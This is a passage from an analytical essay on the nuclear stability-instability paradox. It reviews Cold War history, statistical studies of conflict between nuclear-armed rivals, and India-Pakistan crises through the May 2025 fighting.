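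China's leaders did not trust this arsenal to protect them. Premier Zhou Enlai warned the Soviet premier that China would answer a strike on its nuclear bases by fighting "to the bitter end", which meant the Soviets would face a long conventional war against a much larger population. American intelligence also thought this prospect, and the chance that some Chinese weapons would survive, made a Soviet strike unattractive. On Gerson's account, nuclear weapons played no part in starting the fight, threats to use them turned it into a crisis, and the size of the Chinese army helped contain it.

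### Raising the risk on purpose

Without knowing whether the paradox was true, American strategists tried to make nuclear escalation in Europe more likely so that the Soviet Union would be less tempted to attack.

*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* describes how trip-wire troops and tactical nuclear weapons near the front could start escalation without a new decision by the US president. The troops were too few to stop a full invasion, but an invader would have had to kill them, and the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war after that.

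Other measures were meant to make a deliberate launch more believable. Under limited nuclear options, the United States would strike a few targets and spare others that the Soviet Union valued more. Moscow would then have a reason not to retaliate fully, because it could still lose the spared targets. American planners also wanted counterforce weapons, which could destroy Soviet nuclear forces. In a crisis, these would give a president some reason to strike first, to limit the damage at home. Many analysts doubted that this would work, because enough Soviet weapons would survive to destroy the United States anyway.

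These measures worked against the 1950s remedy of secure forces. Secure forces remove the pressure to launch early, while vulnerable weapons near the front and a counterforce arsenal restore some of it. NATO was accepting a higher chance that any war would become nuclear in return for a lower chance of war. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the size of each change, which nobody could measure.

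The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe. Kapur argues in a footnote that this does not count against the paradox and suggests that NATO's efforts were effective. In the next footnote, however, he says he is making no definite claim about what Soviet leaders intended. He needs such a claim, because deterrence can only have worked if the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked.

Peace alone is weak evidence that NATO's measures worked, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Soviet leaders wanted to invade at some point. Suppose also that, if they wanted to, the chance of an invasion was 5% with effective NATO measures and 50% with useless ones. Peace was then 99% likely if the measures were effective and 90% likely if they were useless. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the measures worked should raise that estimate to only about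 52% after observing peace. If the chance that Soviet leaders wanted to invade was 80%, the estimate should still rise to only about 62%.

Several other things could have kept the peace in Europe. NATO had large armies, and later analysts questioned whether the Soviets had the advantage that worried its planners. Any war in Germany would have been dangerous even without plans to increase the risk. Washington formally adopted its policy of limited nuclear options in 1974, so it can't explain the peace of the previous twenty-five years. The troops in West Berlin are a more plausible explanation, since they were there throughout and Khrushchev did back down. But the city mattered enormously to both sides, and Schram's model predicts that nuclear risk will strengthen deterrence in such places.

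Measures such as stationing trip-wire troops covered only Europe, not places like Angola. If they worked, this would help explain why Europe stayed quiet while wars spread through Asia and Africa, and it is probably the best point in favour of applying the paradox to the Cold War. But the wars were also fought in former colonies. European borders had settled by about 1949, whereas dozens of new states elsewhere had weak governments, armed opponents and a need for foreign weapons.

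### Proxy war before the bomb

Great powers fought proxy wars long before 1945. *The Return of Great Power Proxy Wars?* (Jenne and Siroky, 2023) traces the practice to ancient and medieval times. The closest precedent is the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, in which Germany and Italy sent aircraft and troops to help General Franco's rebels, and the Soviet Union sent tanks, pilots and advisers to the government.

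Spain had most of the features that people associate with nuclear-age proxy wars. All three powers had joined an agreement not to intervene, and Italy described its soldiers as volunteers. When Italian submarines secretly attacked merchant ships in 1937, the British government knew who was responsible, but the conference that met to stop the attacks blamed unnamed "pirates" to avoid a confrontation. The United States later kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea in much the same way, but in 1937 there were no nuclear weapons, and the memory of the First World War was frightening enough to encourage this kind of restraint.

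Stalin's caution over Korea had similar roots. In American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America*, Weathersby traces it to the German invasion of 1941, which nearly destroyed the Soviet regime. Fear of a conventional catastrophe can therefore also push rivals into limited and disguised wars. This extends the paradox beyond nuclear weapons, but it also means that fear of them explains less of why rivals fight such wars.

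*Deterrence Without Peace*, a paper from Connecticut College, compares the Spanish Civil War with the Korean War and the current war in Ukraine. It argues that nuclear weapons made proxy wars more frequent and severe, with deeper involvement by their sponsors. Three wars can't show a change in frequency. The Korean War was deadlier than the Spanish Civil War, but it was also fought between two organised states, alongside American and Chinese armies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons.

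Jenne and Siroky's figures suggest that deterrence discouraged proxy wars. They studied how the five permanent members of the UN Security Council responded to wars for control of a government between 1975 and 2015, counting each year of fighting separately. Great powers backed opposite sides in only 11% of these conflict-years. In 62% they helped only the government, in 8% only its opponents, and in 18% they stayed out. They credit nuclear deterrence for much of this restraint, because states are wary of attacking a nuclear-armed rival's clients. However, their data begin after nuclear parity, so they can't show how common two-sided proxy wars were before it. Most of the period also falls after the Cold War, when Russia could afford few such contests.

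Proxy wars existed before nuclear weapons, but nuclear weapons may have made them less likely to lead to general war between their sponsors. Germany and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in the Spanish Civil War, and two years after it ended they fought each other directly in the largest land war in history. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan over forty years without a general war between them. Nuclear weapons are not the only possible reason, since both countries had just seen what a world war could do and neither claimed the other's territory. But leaders from Truman to Brezhnev repeatedly limited or disguised their wars for fear of a larger one, and the prospect of nuclear destruction gave them a stronger reason to do so than their predecessors had in 1936.

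Nuclear weapons therefore probably kept the rivalry in proxy wars when it might otherwise have ended in a direct one. The evidence that they increased the total amount of fighting is much weaker. The best evidence is Stalin's remark about the bomb in 1950, and Soviet boldness in the 1970s has too many other explanations. The two sides had also been fighting through proxies for twenty years before their arsenals were made secure by submarines that nobody could find.

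## What do statistical studies of nuclear rivals find?

To find out whether nuclear-armed rivals fight more often than they would have without the bomb, political scientists compare many pairs of states over many years. We can learn what leaders feared from histories of Korea or Kargil, but not how often these rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons. The statistical results conflict, partly because there have been so few nuclear rivalries to count.

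### Counting disputes

Most of these studies treat each pair of states in each year as a separate observation, called a dyad-year. India and Pakistan in 1999 make one dyad-year, and Tanzania and Turkey in 1999 make another. For each one, researchers record whether both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons, and whether the two had a militarized interstate dispute. They then use a regression to estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with nuclear weapons, holding other influences on conflict constant. These influences, called controls, typically include distance, alliances, trade and military strength.

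Bailo and Goldsmith assembled a dataset of this kind for 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. They score conflict between each pair of countries in each year on a scale that starts at 0, for no dispute, and rises with the level of force and the number of deaths.

| States with nuclear weapons | Pairs | Dyad-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
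| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons score about 25 times as high for conflict as pairs in which neither does. But most non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about and could not easily fight. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict, including allies such as Britain and France.

Controls deal with part of this problem, but it is harder to account for the fact that states don't acquire nuclear weapons at random. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises, while the weapons themselves had little effect on how often crises occurred. A programme can also provoke an attack. Research published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked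 grows as it gets closer to the bomb and drops sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried.

The answer can therefore depend on the comparison chosen. Suppose an ordinary state has a 2% chance of being attacked each year, a state about to acquire the bomb has a 10% chance, and a state that has just acquired it has a 5% chance. The bomb seems to more than double the danger if we compare the new nuclear state with ordinary states, but to halve it if we compare that state with its own recent past. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if the state had abandoned its programme.

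### Where the figure of 2.7 million came from

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with all other pairs and found support for both halves of the paradox. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in lower-intensity disputes. When only one state had them, disputes and war were both more likely.

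*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) points out that Rauchhaus's earlier study had made nuclear pairs some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. That effect is far too large to believe, and it arose because the data included no wars between two nuclear states. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) shows that Rauchhaus's data contain 62 wars in about 454,800 dyad-years in which at least one state lacked nuclear weapons, and none in the 805 in which both had them.

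A regression estimates the effect that best fits such counts. If nuclear weapons cut the odds of war to a tenth, the model predicts almost no wars in 805 dyad-years, which fits well. A cut to a thousandth fits slightly better, and a cut to a millionth better still. The best fit is zero, which the estimate approaches but never reaches, so the computer stops at a tiny number that depends more on its stopping rule than on how nuclear weapons affect war. Statisticians call this problem separation.

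The data contain very little information about war. At the rate for other pairs, 805 dyad-years would produce about 0.11 wars, so there would be a 90% chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons made no difference. If the weapons cut the risk to a tenth, the chance of seeing none would be 99%. The absence of war would mean more if these pairs would otherwise have fought unusually often, but nobody knows how often they would have fought. At 20 times the ordinary rate, we would expect about 2.2 wars, and the chance of seeing none would be only 11%.

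Bell and Miller replaced the runaway estimate using a common correction called Firth's method. In a simple comparison without controls, this amounts to adding half an observation to each of the four counts (war and no war, for nuclear pairs and for others). The rate of war becomes 62.5 in 454,815 for other pairs and 0.5 in 806 for nuclear pairs. Nuclear pairs then look about 4.5 times as likely to go to war, although the data contain no war between them. Beiser-McGrath gives the ratio as six, using rounded rates, and recommends a different correction that cannot reverse the direction of the data in this way. Rainey (2016) had already objected in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* that Firth's method often adds too much information to the data and makes results look more certain than they should.

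Bell and Miller concluded that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. That is a reasonable reading of 805 dyad-years without a war, but it is not evidence that nuclear weapons don't prevent war. One war in 805 dyad-years would be about nine times the rate for other pairs, so coding Kargil as a war could reverse the raw comparison.

### Are nuclear states bolder in small disputes?

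Rauchhaus found that nuclear pairs took more risks in small disputes, while Bell and Miller found no significant difference in low-level belligerence between nuclear pairs and other pairs. Separation doesn't explain this disagreement, because nuclear-armed states have had many small disputes with each other.

Bailo and Goldsmith point out that Bell and Miller, unlike Rauchhaus, controlled for previous conflict. This keeps the model from attributing to nuclear weapons a dispute that predates them, as in Kashmir. But it can also hide part of a real effect. If nuclear weapons encourage a raid this year, and the raid provokes another clash next year, the model may attribute the second clash to the raid and not to nuclear weapons. So Rauchhaus probably overstates the effect, and Bell and Miller may understate it.

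Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons. They argue that states expand their interests after acquiring the bomb and so have more to quarrel about. They found less support for an idea closer to Kapur's account of Pakistan, that states use the bomb as a shield while attacking countries with stronger conventional forces.

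Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed this result and found it much less robust than it had seemed. It depended on including every pair of states and on pooling them in one regression, which assumes that the controls capture all the relevant differences between pairs. The United States, for example, might have had many disputes with weaker countries even without nuclear weapons, because it is a superpower, and pooling can make those disputes look like an effect of the bomb. When Suh allowed for such differences between pairs, the emboldening effect weakened, but other states were still less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes.

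Suh's study covers nuclear-armed states in general, so it tests a theory about two nuclear-armed rivals only indirectly. It is still relevant to the low-risk version of the paradox, which assumes that nuclear threats don't deter when the stakes are small. Most militarized disputes are small, yet nuclear weapons seem to deter some of them. Beardsley and Asal similarly found that the opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence. This fits Jervis's view that fear of escalation extends to small fights. But many of the challengers in these studies had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a challenger with a secure nuclear arsenal might be less cautious.

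### Do safer arsenals bring more disputes?

All these comparisons group states by whether they have nuclear weapons. Snyder's argument, however, was about whether both arsenals were secure, and two states can have nuclear weapons for years before both arsenals are.

Kroenig and Trager tested this claim in the unpublished 2015 draft that contains their formal model. They compared pairs of nuclear states with one another from 1950 to 1992, when these pairs had 46 militarized disputes. A shift from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a dispute, which would raise a 2% annual chance to 21%. The result held after they added controls, and they found no sign that states had stabilized their balance because they expected conflict.

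This is the largest effect in the literature and the one that best fits Snyder's argument, but it depends on a crude measure of stability. In their main measure, a balance is stable if each state can deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. They judged this by comparing the range of each state's bombers and missiles with the distance between the two capitals, and gave any state with submarine-launched missiles unlimited range. Bombers parked in the open would pass this test, although a surprise attack could destroy them.

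The measure probably also starts the stable period too early. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis of 1962 may well fall within it, although the United States still had a large nuclear lead at the time. Geography could add to the problem, because neighbours come within range of each other sooner than distant states and have more to fight over.

Kroenig and Trager also tried a stricter measure, in which a balance is unstable if one state has more than 75% of the pair's warheads, or more than three times as many as the other. They report substantial increases in conflict under several measures of stability, which supports their conclusion. But a state's share of warheads is a poor measure of whether its weapons would survive a first strike. The Soviet Union had 40,723 warheads in 1986, so its balance with any state that had fewer than about 13,600 would count as unstable. That includes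 its balances with Britain and France, even though their missile submarines could have destroyed Moscow after a Soviet first strike.

The draft's formal model also predicts conventional wars, whereas the 46 disputes include threats and shows of force, which can be as limited as sending a warship past a rival's coast. The test is therefore good evidence that nuclear powers had more disputes once they could reach each other, but weaker evidence that secure arsenals made them more willing to fight.

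### Artificial twins for three rivalries

Bailo and Goldsmith think that statistical studies of all pairs of countries cover too many kinds of cases, and that historical studies of single rivalries cover too few. The statistical studies compare India and Pakistan with countries that will never seek the bomb or fight each other. Historians keep studying the American-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani rivalries, which became famous because they seemed to fit the theory.

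Their alternative, synthetic control, compares a rivalry with a weighted average of other pairs of states. For each of three rivalries, they chose a pool of 17 to 27 other pairs with a similar amount of past conflict. They then calculated the weights that made the average most closely resemble the real rivalry before its second member acquired nuclear weapons. They matched on past conflict and 21 other characteristics, such as distance, trade and type of government. They used the same weighted average for the years afterward to estimate what would have happened if the second state hadn't acquired nuclear weapons.

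India and Pakistan's twin, for example, is 56.5% Egypt and Israel, 32.4% Greece and Turkey, 10.6% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and 0.5% Chile and Argentina. If Egypt and Israel scored 2 for conflict in some year, Greece and Turkey scored 1, and the other two pairs scored 0, the twin would score about 1.5.

| Rivalry | Both had the bomb from | Largest parts of the twin | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
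| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel (57%), Greece–Turkey (32%) | Well above the twin |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica (53%), Greece–Turkey (35%) | Close to the twin, and near zero |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia (35%), Greece–Turkey (29%) | Below the twin |

Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts. Powell's model may explain why, because it predicts trouble mainly when the weaker state cares more about the dispute. Bailo and Goldsmith judged that Pakistan cared more than India about Kashmir, while neither China nor India cared enough about their border after the 1960s to run much risk. The same reasoning predicts more conflict between North Korea and the United States, since North Korea's leaders would be fighting for their survival. That prediction failed, so the condition explains only one of the two cases where it should apply.

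The method is an improvement on comparing India and Pakistan with Tanzania and Turkey, but each of the three results has weaknesses. Egypt and Israel, which make up more than half of India and Pakistan's twin, signed a peace treaty in 1979 and had stopped fighting by 1990. India and Pakistan had made no such peace, so they could have become more violent than their twin even without nuclear weapons. The uprising in Kashmir also began at almost the same time as Pakistan acquired the bomb, and synthetic control can't separate the effects of the two. Israel was a nuclear power for most of the period, so the twin is not wholly non-nuclear.

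The rise after 1990 also reflects how Bailo and Goldsmith measured conflict. They averaged scores over five years and gave no extra weight to deaths beyond 1,000 in a year. By this measure, the years around the Kargil war look more violent than those around the wars of 1965 and 1971, which both killed more people. This is because Kargil followed years of steady clashes, while the earlier wars interrupted fairly quiet periods. The result shows that fighting became more constant, which could mean that nuclear weapons had replaced large wars with frequent small ones.

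Tension between China and India fell, but the reason may have been unrelated to nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Beijing in 1988, the year Bailo and Goldsmith say India became nuclear-capable, and the visit largely resolved a border dispute that had flared up in 1984. The improvement in relations could have hidden an increase in risk-taking. The data also end in 2010, before the border standoff of 2017 and the deadly clash of 2020.

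The North Korean case is the weakest. It covers only four years after the country's first nuclear test, when North Korea had no proven way to hit the United States, so the two were not mutually vulnerable. In a typical year before the test, the twin's conflict score differed from the real one by about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.6 for India and Pakistan's twin. In 2010, a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. Their deaths don't count in the American-North Korean score because they were South Korean, although attacking an ally is a natural way to test a nuclear-armed rival. Bailo and Goldsmith reply that conflict didn't jump in later years either. They contrast the missile launches and verbal threats after 2010 with North Korea's shooting down of an American aircraft in 1969, which killed 31 people.

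Three older rivalries had too few years of data to build a twin, so Bailo and Goldsmith plotted conflict over time instead. American conflict with the Soviet Union rose after the United States acquired the bomb in 1945, but it didn't clearly jump again when the Soviet Union followed in 1949. Conflict between China and the United States showed a similar pattern. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union did increase after China's first test in 1964, then faded after about two decades. Gerson's account of the 1969 border war gives reasons other than the bomb for the worst of that conflict.

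### Proxy wars and cyber operations

These tests count disputes in which one state openly threatens or attacks another, so they can miss proxy wars such as those in Angola and Afghanistan. If nuclear weapons push rivals towards such wars, the tests may not detect the effect.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found that such conflict was significantly more likely when both states had nuclear weapons. They think earlier studies gave mixed results because those studies overlooked indirect conflict. The term covers proxy war, training and equipping foreign forces, covert action and cyber operations in *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode with both researchers.

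This is the most relevant recent evidence for the paradox, because it measures the kind of conflict Cold War rivals took part in. But nuclear powers also tend to have spies, money and allies all over the world. The United States and the Soviet Union could back opposite sides in Angola, while most non-nuclear rivals lacked the means to do so. Controlling for military strength helps only partly, because few non-nuclear states since 1945 have had the global reach needed for a fair comparison.

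This finding and Jenne and Siroky's, that great powers were on opposite sides in only 11% of the conflict-years studied, can both be true. Two nuclear powers may stay out of most foreign civil wars, or help the same side, and still back opposing sides more often than other pairs of states do. Some of the extra indirect conflict may have replaced open fighting.

Cyber operations, such as stealing data or shutting down a rival's computer systems, seem an obvious place to look for the paradox because they usually kill nobody and the attacker can deny them. In *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability*, Leach (2018) tested the idea with a dataset of cyber incidents from 2001 to 2014 that focuses on rival states. Leach predicted that incidents would be more frequent between states that could threaten each other with nuclear weapons. The analysis controlled for whether the two states were neighbours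 or strategic rivals, and then for whether only one had nuclear weapons and whether the attacker did. Leach concludes that the paradox extends to cyber conflict.

The test can't support that conclusion, because it measures the severity of incidents, not their frequency. Leach acknowledges that severity is not the ideal measure and uses it because cyber data are scarce. But frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. If a nuclear pair had 50 minor intrusions and a non-nuclear pair had two damaging ones, the nuclear pair would have far more incidents, as the hypothesis predicts, but a lower average severity. A cautious challenger trying to stay below the threshold would probably choose many minor intrusions.

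States also have reasons for restraint in cyberspace that are unrelated to nuclear weapons. Leach quotes Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, who find little of the most dangerous behaviour there but "a great deal of provocative friction". They attribute this partly to the attackers' own wish to stay connected. A state that relies on the internet for trade and spying might avoid wrecking it even if its rival had no nuclear weapons. A better test would count incidents per year for nuclear and non-nuclear rivals with similar computer skills, including rivals that had no incidents.

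### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Finding on lower-level conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | Nuclear pairs and all others | More risk-taking |
| Bell and Miller | Nuclear pairs and all others, allowing for earlier conflict | No significant difference |
| Suh | Nuclear and non-nuclear states | No robust emboldening, and fewer attacks on nuclear states |
| Kroenig and Trager (draft) | Stable and unstable nuclear pairs | Disputes 10.5 times as likely in stable pairs |
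| Bailo and Goldsmith | Three rivalries and their artificial twins | An increase only for India–Pakistan |
| Leach | Cyber incidents between rivals | Said to support the paradox, but measures severity |
| Atwell and Logan | Nuclear pairs and others, including indirect conflict | Indirect conflict more likely |

Some of these findings are compatible. Bell and Miller could be right that acquiring the bomb has no clear effect on open disputes, even if Atwell and Logan are right that it leads to more proxy wars. Kroenig and Trager could also be right that disputes become more common when arsenals become secure, since a study that groups all nuclear pairs together would obscure the difference between those with secure arsenals and those with vulnerable ones.

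Rauchhaus does disagree with Bell and Miller about the same question. So few rivalries produce most of the conflict in these data that reasonable choices of method can change the answer. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, five of the 44 nuclear pairs account for about 85% of all the conflict, calculated by multiplying each pair's average score by its number of years. India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter, with under 2% of the dyad-years. The other four pairs are the United States with China, Russia and Pakistan, and Russia with China. A control variable that happens to explain the Kashmir conflict well could remove much of the apparent effect of nuclear weapons.

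The number of dyad-years makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The United States belongs to three of those five pairs, so an American president who took more risks could raise the conflict scores of all three at once. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2024) notes that earlier studies found ignoring such connections can make estimates look too precise, and that most applied researchers still haven't changed their methods. Several results in the table depend on whether an effect is statistically significant, which this mistake can change.

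The standard list of disputes is not always reliable. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, spent five years checking it against the historical record. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, over 10% of the total, because they could find no militarized incident or because the disputes duplicated other entries. If the same proportion applied to the 46 disputes in Kroenig and Trager's test, about five would be dropped.

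## Does fighting below the nuclear threshold stay below it?

Counting disputes shows how often rivals fight, but not how close each fight comes to nuclear use. Both versions of the paradox assume that a challenger knows roughly where the threshold lies. India and Pakistan have tested that assumption in five crises since the Kargil war, all of which began when militants attacked in territory India governs. Each time, India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and Pakistan denied that its government was involved.

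Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, describes all five from the viewpoint of a former Indian diplomat.

| Crisis | Trigger | Deepest Indian strike | Weapons used | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament, then on an army camp | Shelling across the Line of Control | Artillery | Pakistan promised American envoys that it would stop infiltration |
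| 2008 | Three-day attack on Mumbai, with more than 170 dead | None | None | Pakistan detained militant leaders under American pressure |
| 2016 | Attack on an army camp at Uri, with 19 soldiers dead | Short raids across the Line of Control | Special forces on the ground | India said it had finished, and Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
| 2019 | Car bomb at Pulwama, with at least 40 paramilitaries dead | Balakot, in Pakistan proper | Combat aircraft on both sides | Pakistan returned a captured pilot after American mediation |
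| 2025 | Shooting of 26 civilians at Pahalgam | Airbases across Pakistan, one of them near the capital | Cruise and ballistic missiles, drones, artillery | Ceasefire after four days, with American help that India denies |

In 2001–02, India mobilised its army, and nearly a million soldiers from the two countries faced each other. Mishra, still India's national security adviser, later said the government had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border, though he doubted Pakistan would actually use them. In 2008, India did not retaliate with force. Some officials in Delhi told Sood they thought Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India, while others thought India couldn't hit the militants' leaders without killing bystanders.

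India had quietly made small raids across the Line of Control before 2016, but that year it announced them. Pakistan blamed the deaths of two of its soldiers on shelling, so it did not have to retaliate. In 2019, India bombed a target outside the disputed territory, and Pakistan sent aircraft across the line the next morning. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wrote that it took hours to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects Pompeo exaggerated somewhat. If Pompeo was even partly right, both governments misread how close the other was to the nuclear threshold.

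India's response has grown in reach and weaponry in every crisis since 2008. The 2025 conflict still killed fewer than 200 people, far fewer than Kargil. This contrast between reach and deaths probably explains why *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the conflict the worst direct violence since 1999, while *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971.

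The rise could have causes other than growing confidence about the threshold. By 2025, India had precise long-range weapons it had lacked in 2008. Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, had promised a more forceful policy, and Western governments did not criticise the 2016 raids. India also learned from each strike only that it had stayed below Pakistan's threshold that day, not how far below.

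### Cold Start and the 70-kilometre missile

India spent about $1.5 billion and suffered 798 casualties in the mobilisation of 2001–02, though no war followed. Its reserve formations took more than a month to reach the border. By then, Pakistan had mobilised too, and India had lost the chance for a quick punitive attack.

Indian strategists responded with an idea called Cold Start. Brigade-sized forces would cross the border within days and make shallow attacks, too small to threaten Pakistan's survival. South Asian Voices (2025) describes the aim as capturing territory quickly to extract concessions. Indian officials said they had not adopted the plan, but Pakistan prepared for it.

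In 2002, General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's arsenal, said the country would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was at stake. Pakistan later built the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 70 kilometres that it could fire at an invading force, which suggests a much lower threshold. It also adopted "full-spectrum deterrence", which threatens nuclear use at every level of war, including against conventional attacks. India does not distinguish between small and large nuclear weapons, so using a Nasr against a few tanks could still bring full nuclear retaliation.

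In the worked example with a weak challenger, the defender could fight for the valley alone at a nuclear risk of 0.1%, and it expected to gain about 3 by doing so. Cold Start is meant to create such an option. It weakens the high-risk version of the paradox, because a weak challenger can no longer count on the defender having to choose between a full war and nothing. The Nasr is meant to remove that option. If it raises the nuclear risk of the limited response above about 0.4%, the defender does better by yielding, and the challenger is protected again.

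If we treat India as the challenger, as Pakistan does, the same measures affect the low-risk version. Cold Start makes an Indian attack more tempting by keeping it small enough to seem safe, and the Nasr missile makes it less tempting by adding nuclear danger. The Nasr could therefore discourage Indian offensives while encouraging militant attacks on India. Whether it reduces violence overall depends on which effect is larger.

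In May 2025, India attacked Pakistan with missiles, drones and artillery but did not send in its army. The Nasr may have helped deter a ground invasion, though India may not have wanted to launch one. It does little to deter cruise missiles launched from Indian airspace. *Pakistan's nuclear deterrence promises under scrutiny as conventional military build-up rises* (IANS, 2026) summarises a report that calls the promise of full-spectrum deterrence "false and misleading". In *Post Sindoor*, Bommakanti (2026) writes that Pakistan's leaders have since concluded that they need stronger conventional forces. If so, they no longer expect nuclear threats to stop every kind of attack.

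### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. Pakistan called it a false-flag operation. The next day, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had governed how the two countries shared the rivers since 1960 and had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

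India attacked nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May. Seven were in or near Kashmir, but the other two, in Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the heart of Punjab, where India had not struck since 1971. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a detailed reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, India chose these cities to signal that nowhere in Pakistan was safe. India avoided military targets, called its action "non-escalatory" and told Pakistan's military that it would stop if Pakistan did. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 40 civilians, while India said they had killed more than 100 terrorists.

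India may have lost more jets because of its restraint. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six, Clary found evidence for up to four, and NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* also puts the number at four. Attacking Pakistan's air defences first would have made the operation safer for the pilots, but it would have killed Pakistani soldiers and looked like the start of a larger war.

Pakistan could have claimed victory and stopped, but the following night drones flew at 15 places, by India's count. Pakistan's military denied sending them. The next morning India hit air defence radars in Pakistan and called this a response in kind, but Pakistanis who believed the denial saw an unprovoked second attack. India also hit targets in Karachi and Lahore, far larger cities than those the drones had approached, so even Pakistanis who knew about the drones might have thought India was escalating.

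On 8 May, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, said the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after what American officials described to CNN as alarming intelligence, he telephoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. The officials did not say what the intelligence was, but it can't have been a report of the worst fighting, which came later that night.

Early on 10 May, India attacked at least 11 military sites. One was Nur Khan airbase, which is near enough to Islamabad for the explosions to wake people there and just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters in a story carried by BusinessWorld, "That left us with no option but to retaliate." The order of events is less clear than Dar suggests, because Indian press accounts say that air defences had intercepted a Pakistani ballistic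 missile at least two hours before the Nur Khan strike.

At 7:30 that morning, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. By then, Pakistan's army chief had spoken to Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and Pakistan was trying to reach India's military by hotline. The ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m. Indian time. President Trump announced it and credited American mediation, but India insisted that the two countries had agreed on it themselves.

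The Stimson Center account concludes that both sides calibrated their attacks with some success, but notes that by the last night neither could have been sure whose turn it was. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that India meant to deliver the final strike, a principle described in August 2026 by General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict. India had cleared Sargodha airbase for further attack even after Pakistan asked to talk. If Pakistan had followed the same rule, neither side could have stopped first.

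Chauhan also revised India's account of Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, where Pakistan is rumoured to store nuclear weapons. India's air force had denied hitting the site, and Clary had found almost no evidence that it did. Chauhan now said that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, might have come down there by accident after failing to find a radar. By his account, India may have unintentionally hit a suspected nuclear site during a battle it believed it was controlling. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* argues that gaps in his account expose the risk of nuclear escalation.

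### Did nuclear weapons limit the fighting or encourage it?

Nuclear weapons may have limited the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. There is no evidence that any piloted aircraft entered the other country's airspace, and the two armies did not exchange fire along the border outside Kashmir. India invaded Pakistan in 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons. In 2025, India had the larger forces and apparently the upper hand in the air by the last night, but it accepted a ceasefire within hours. But its aircraft losses on 7 May also gave it good reason to keep pilots out of Pakistani airspace, and it had said from the beginning that it would stop when Pakistan did.

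The other reading is that both sides accepted deeper strikes because they were confident the fighting would not go nuclear. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries and concluded that both sides took more conventional risks because they thought they could fight below the threshold. One former Indian officer was confident that the Nur Khan strike would not lead to nuclear war because "if you go nuclear it is going to affect both sides equally badly". His reasoning closely matches the low-risk version of the paradox. But the interviews took place after the crisis had ended safely, when it was easy to be confident, and the people who chose the targets may have reasoned differently.

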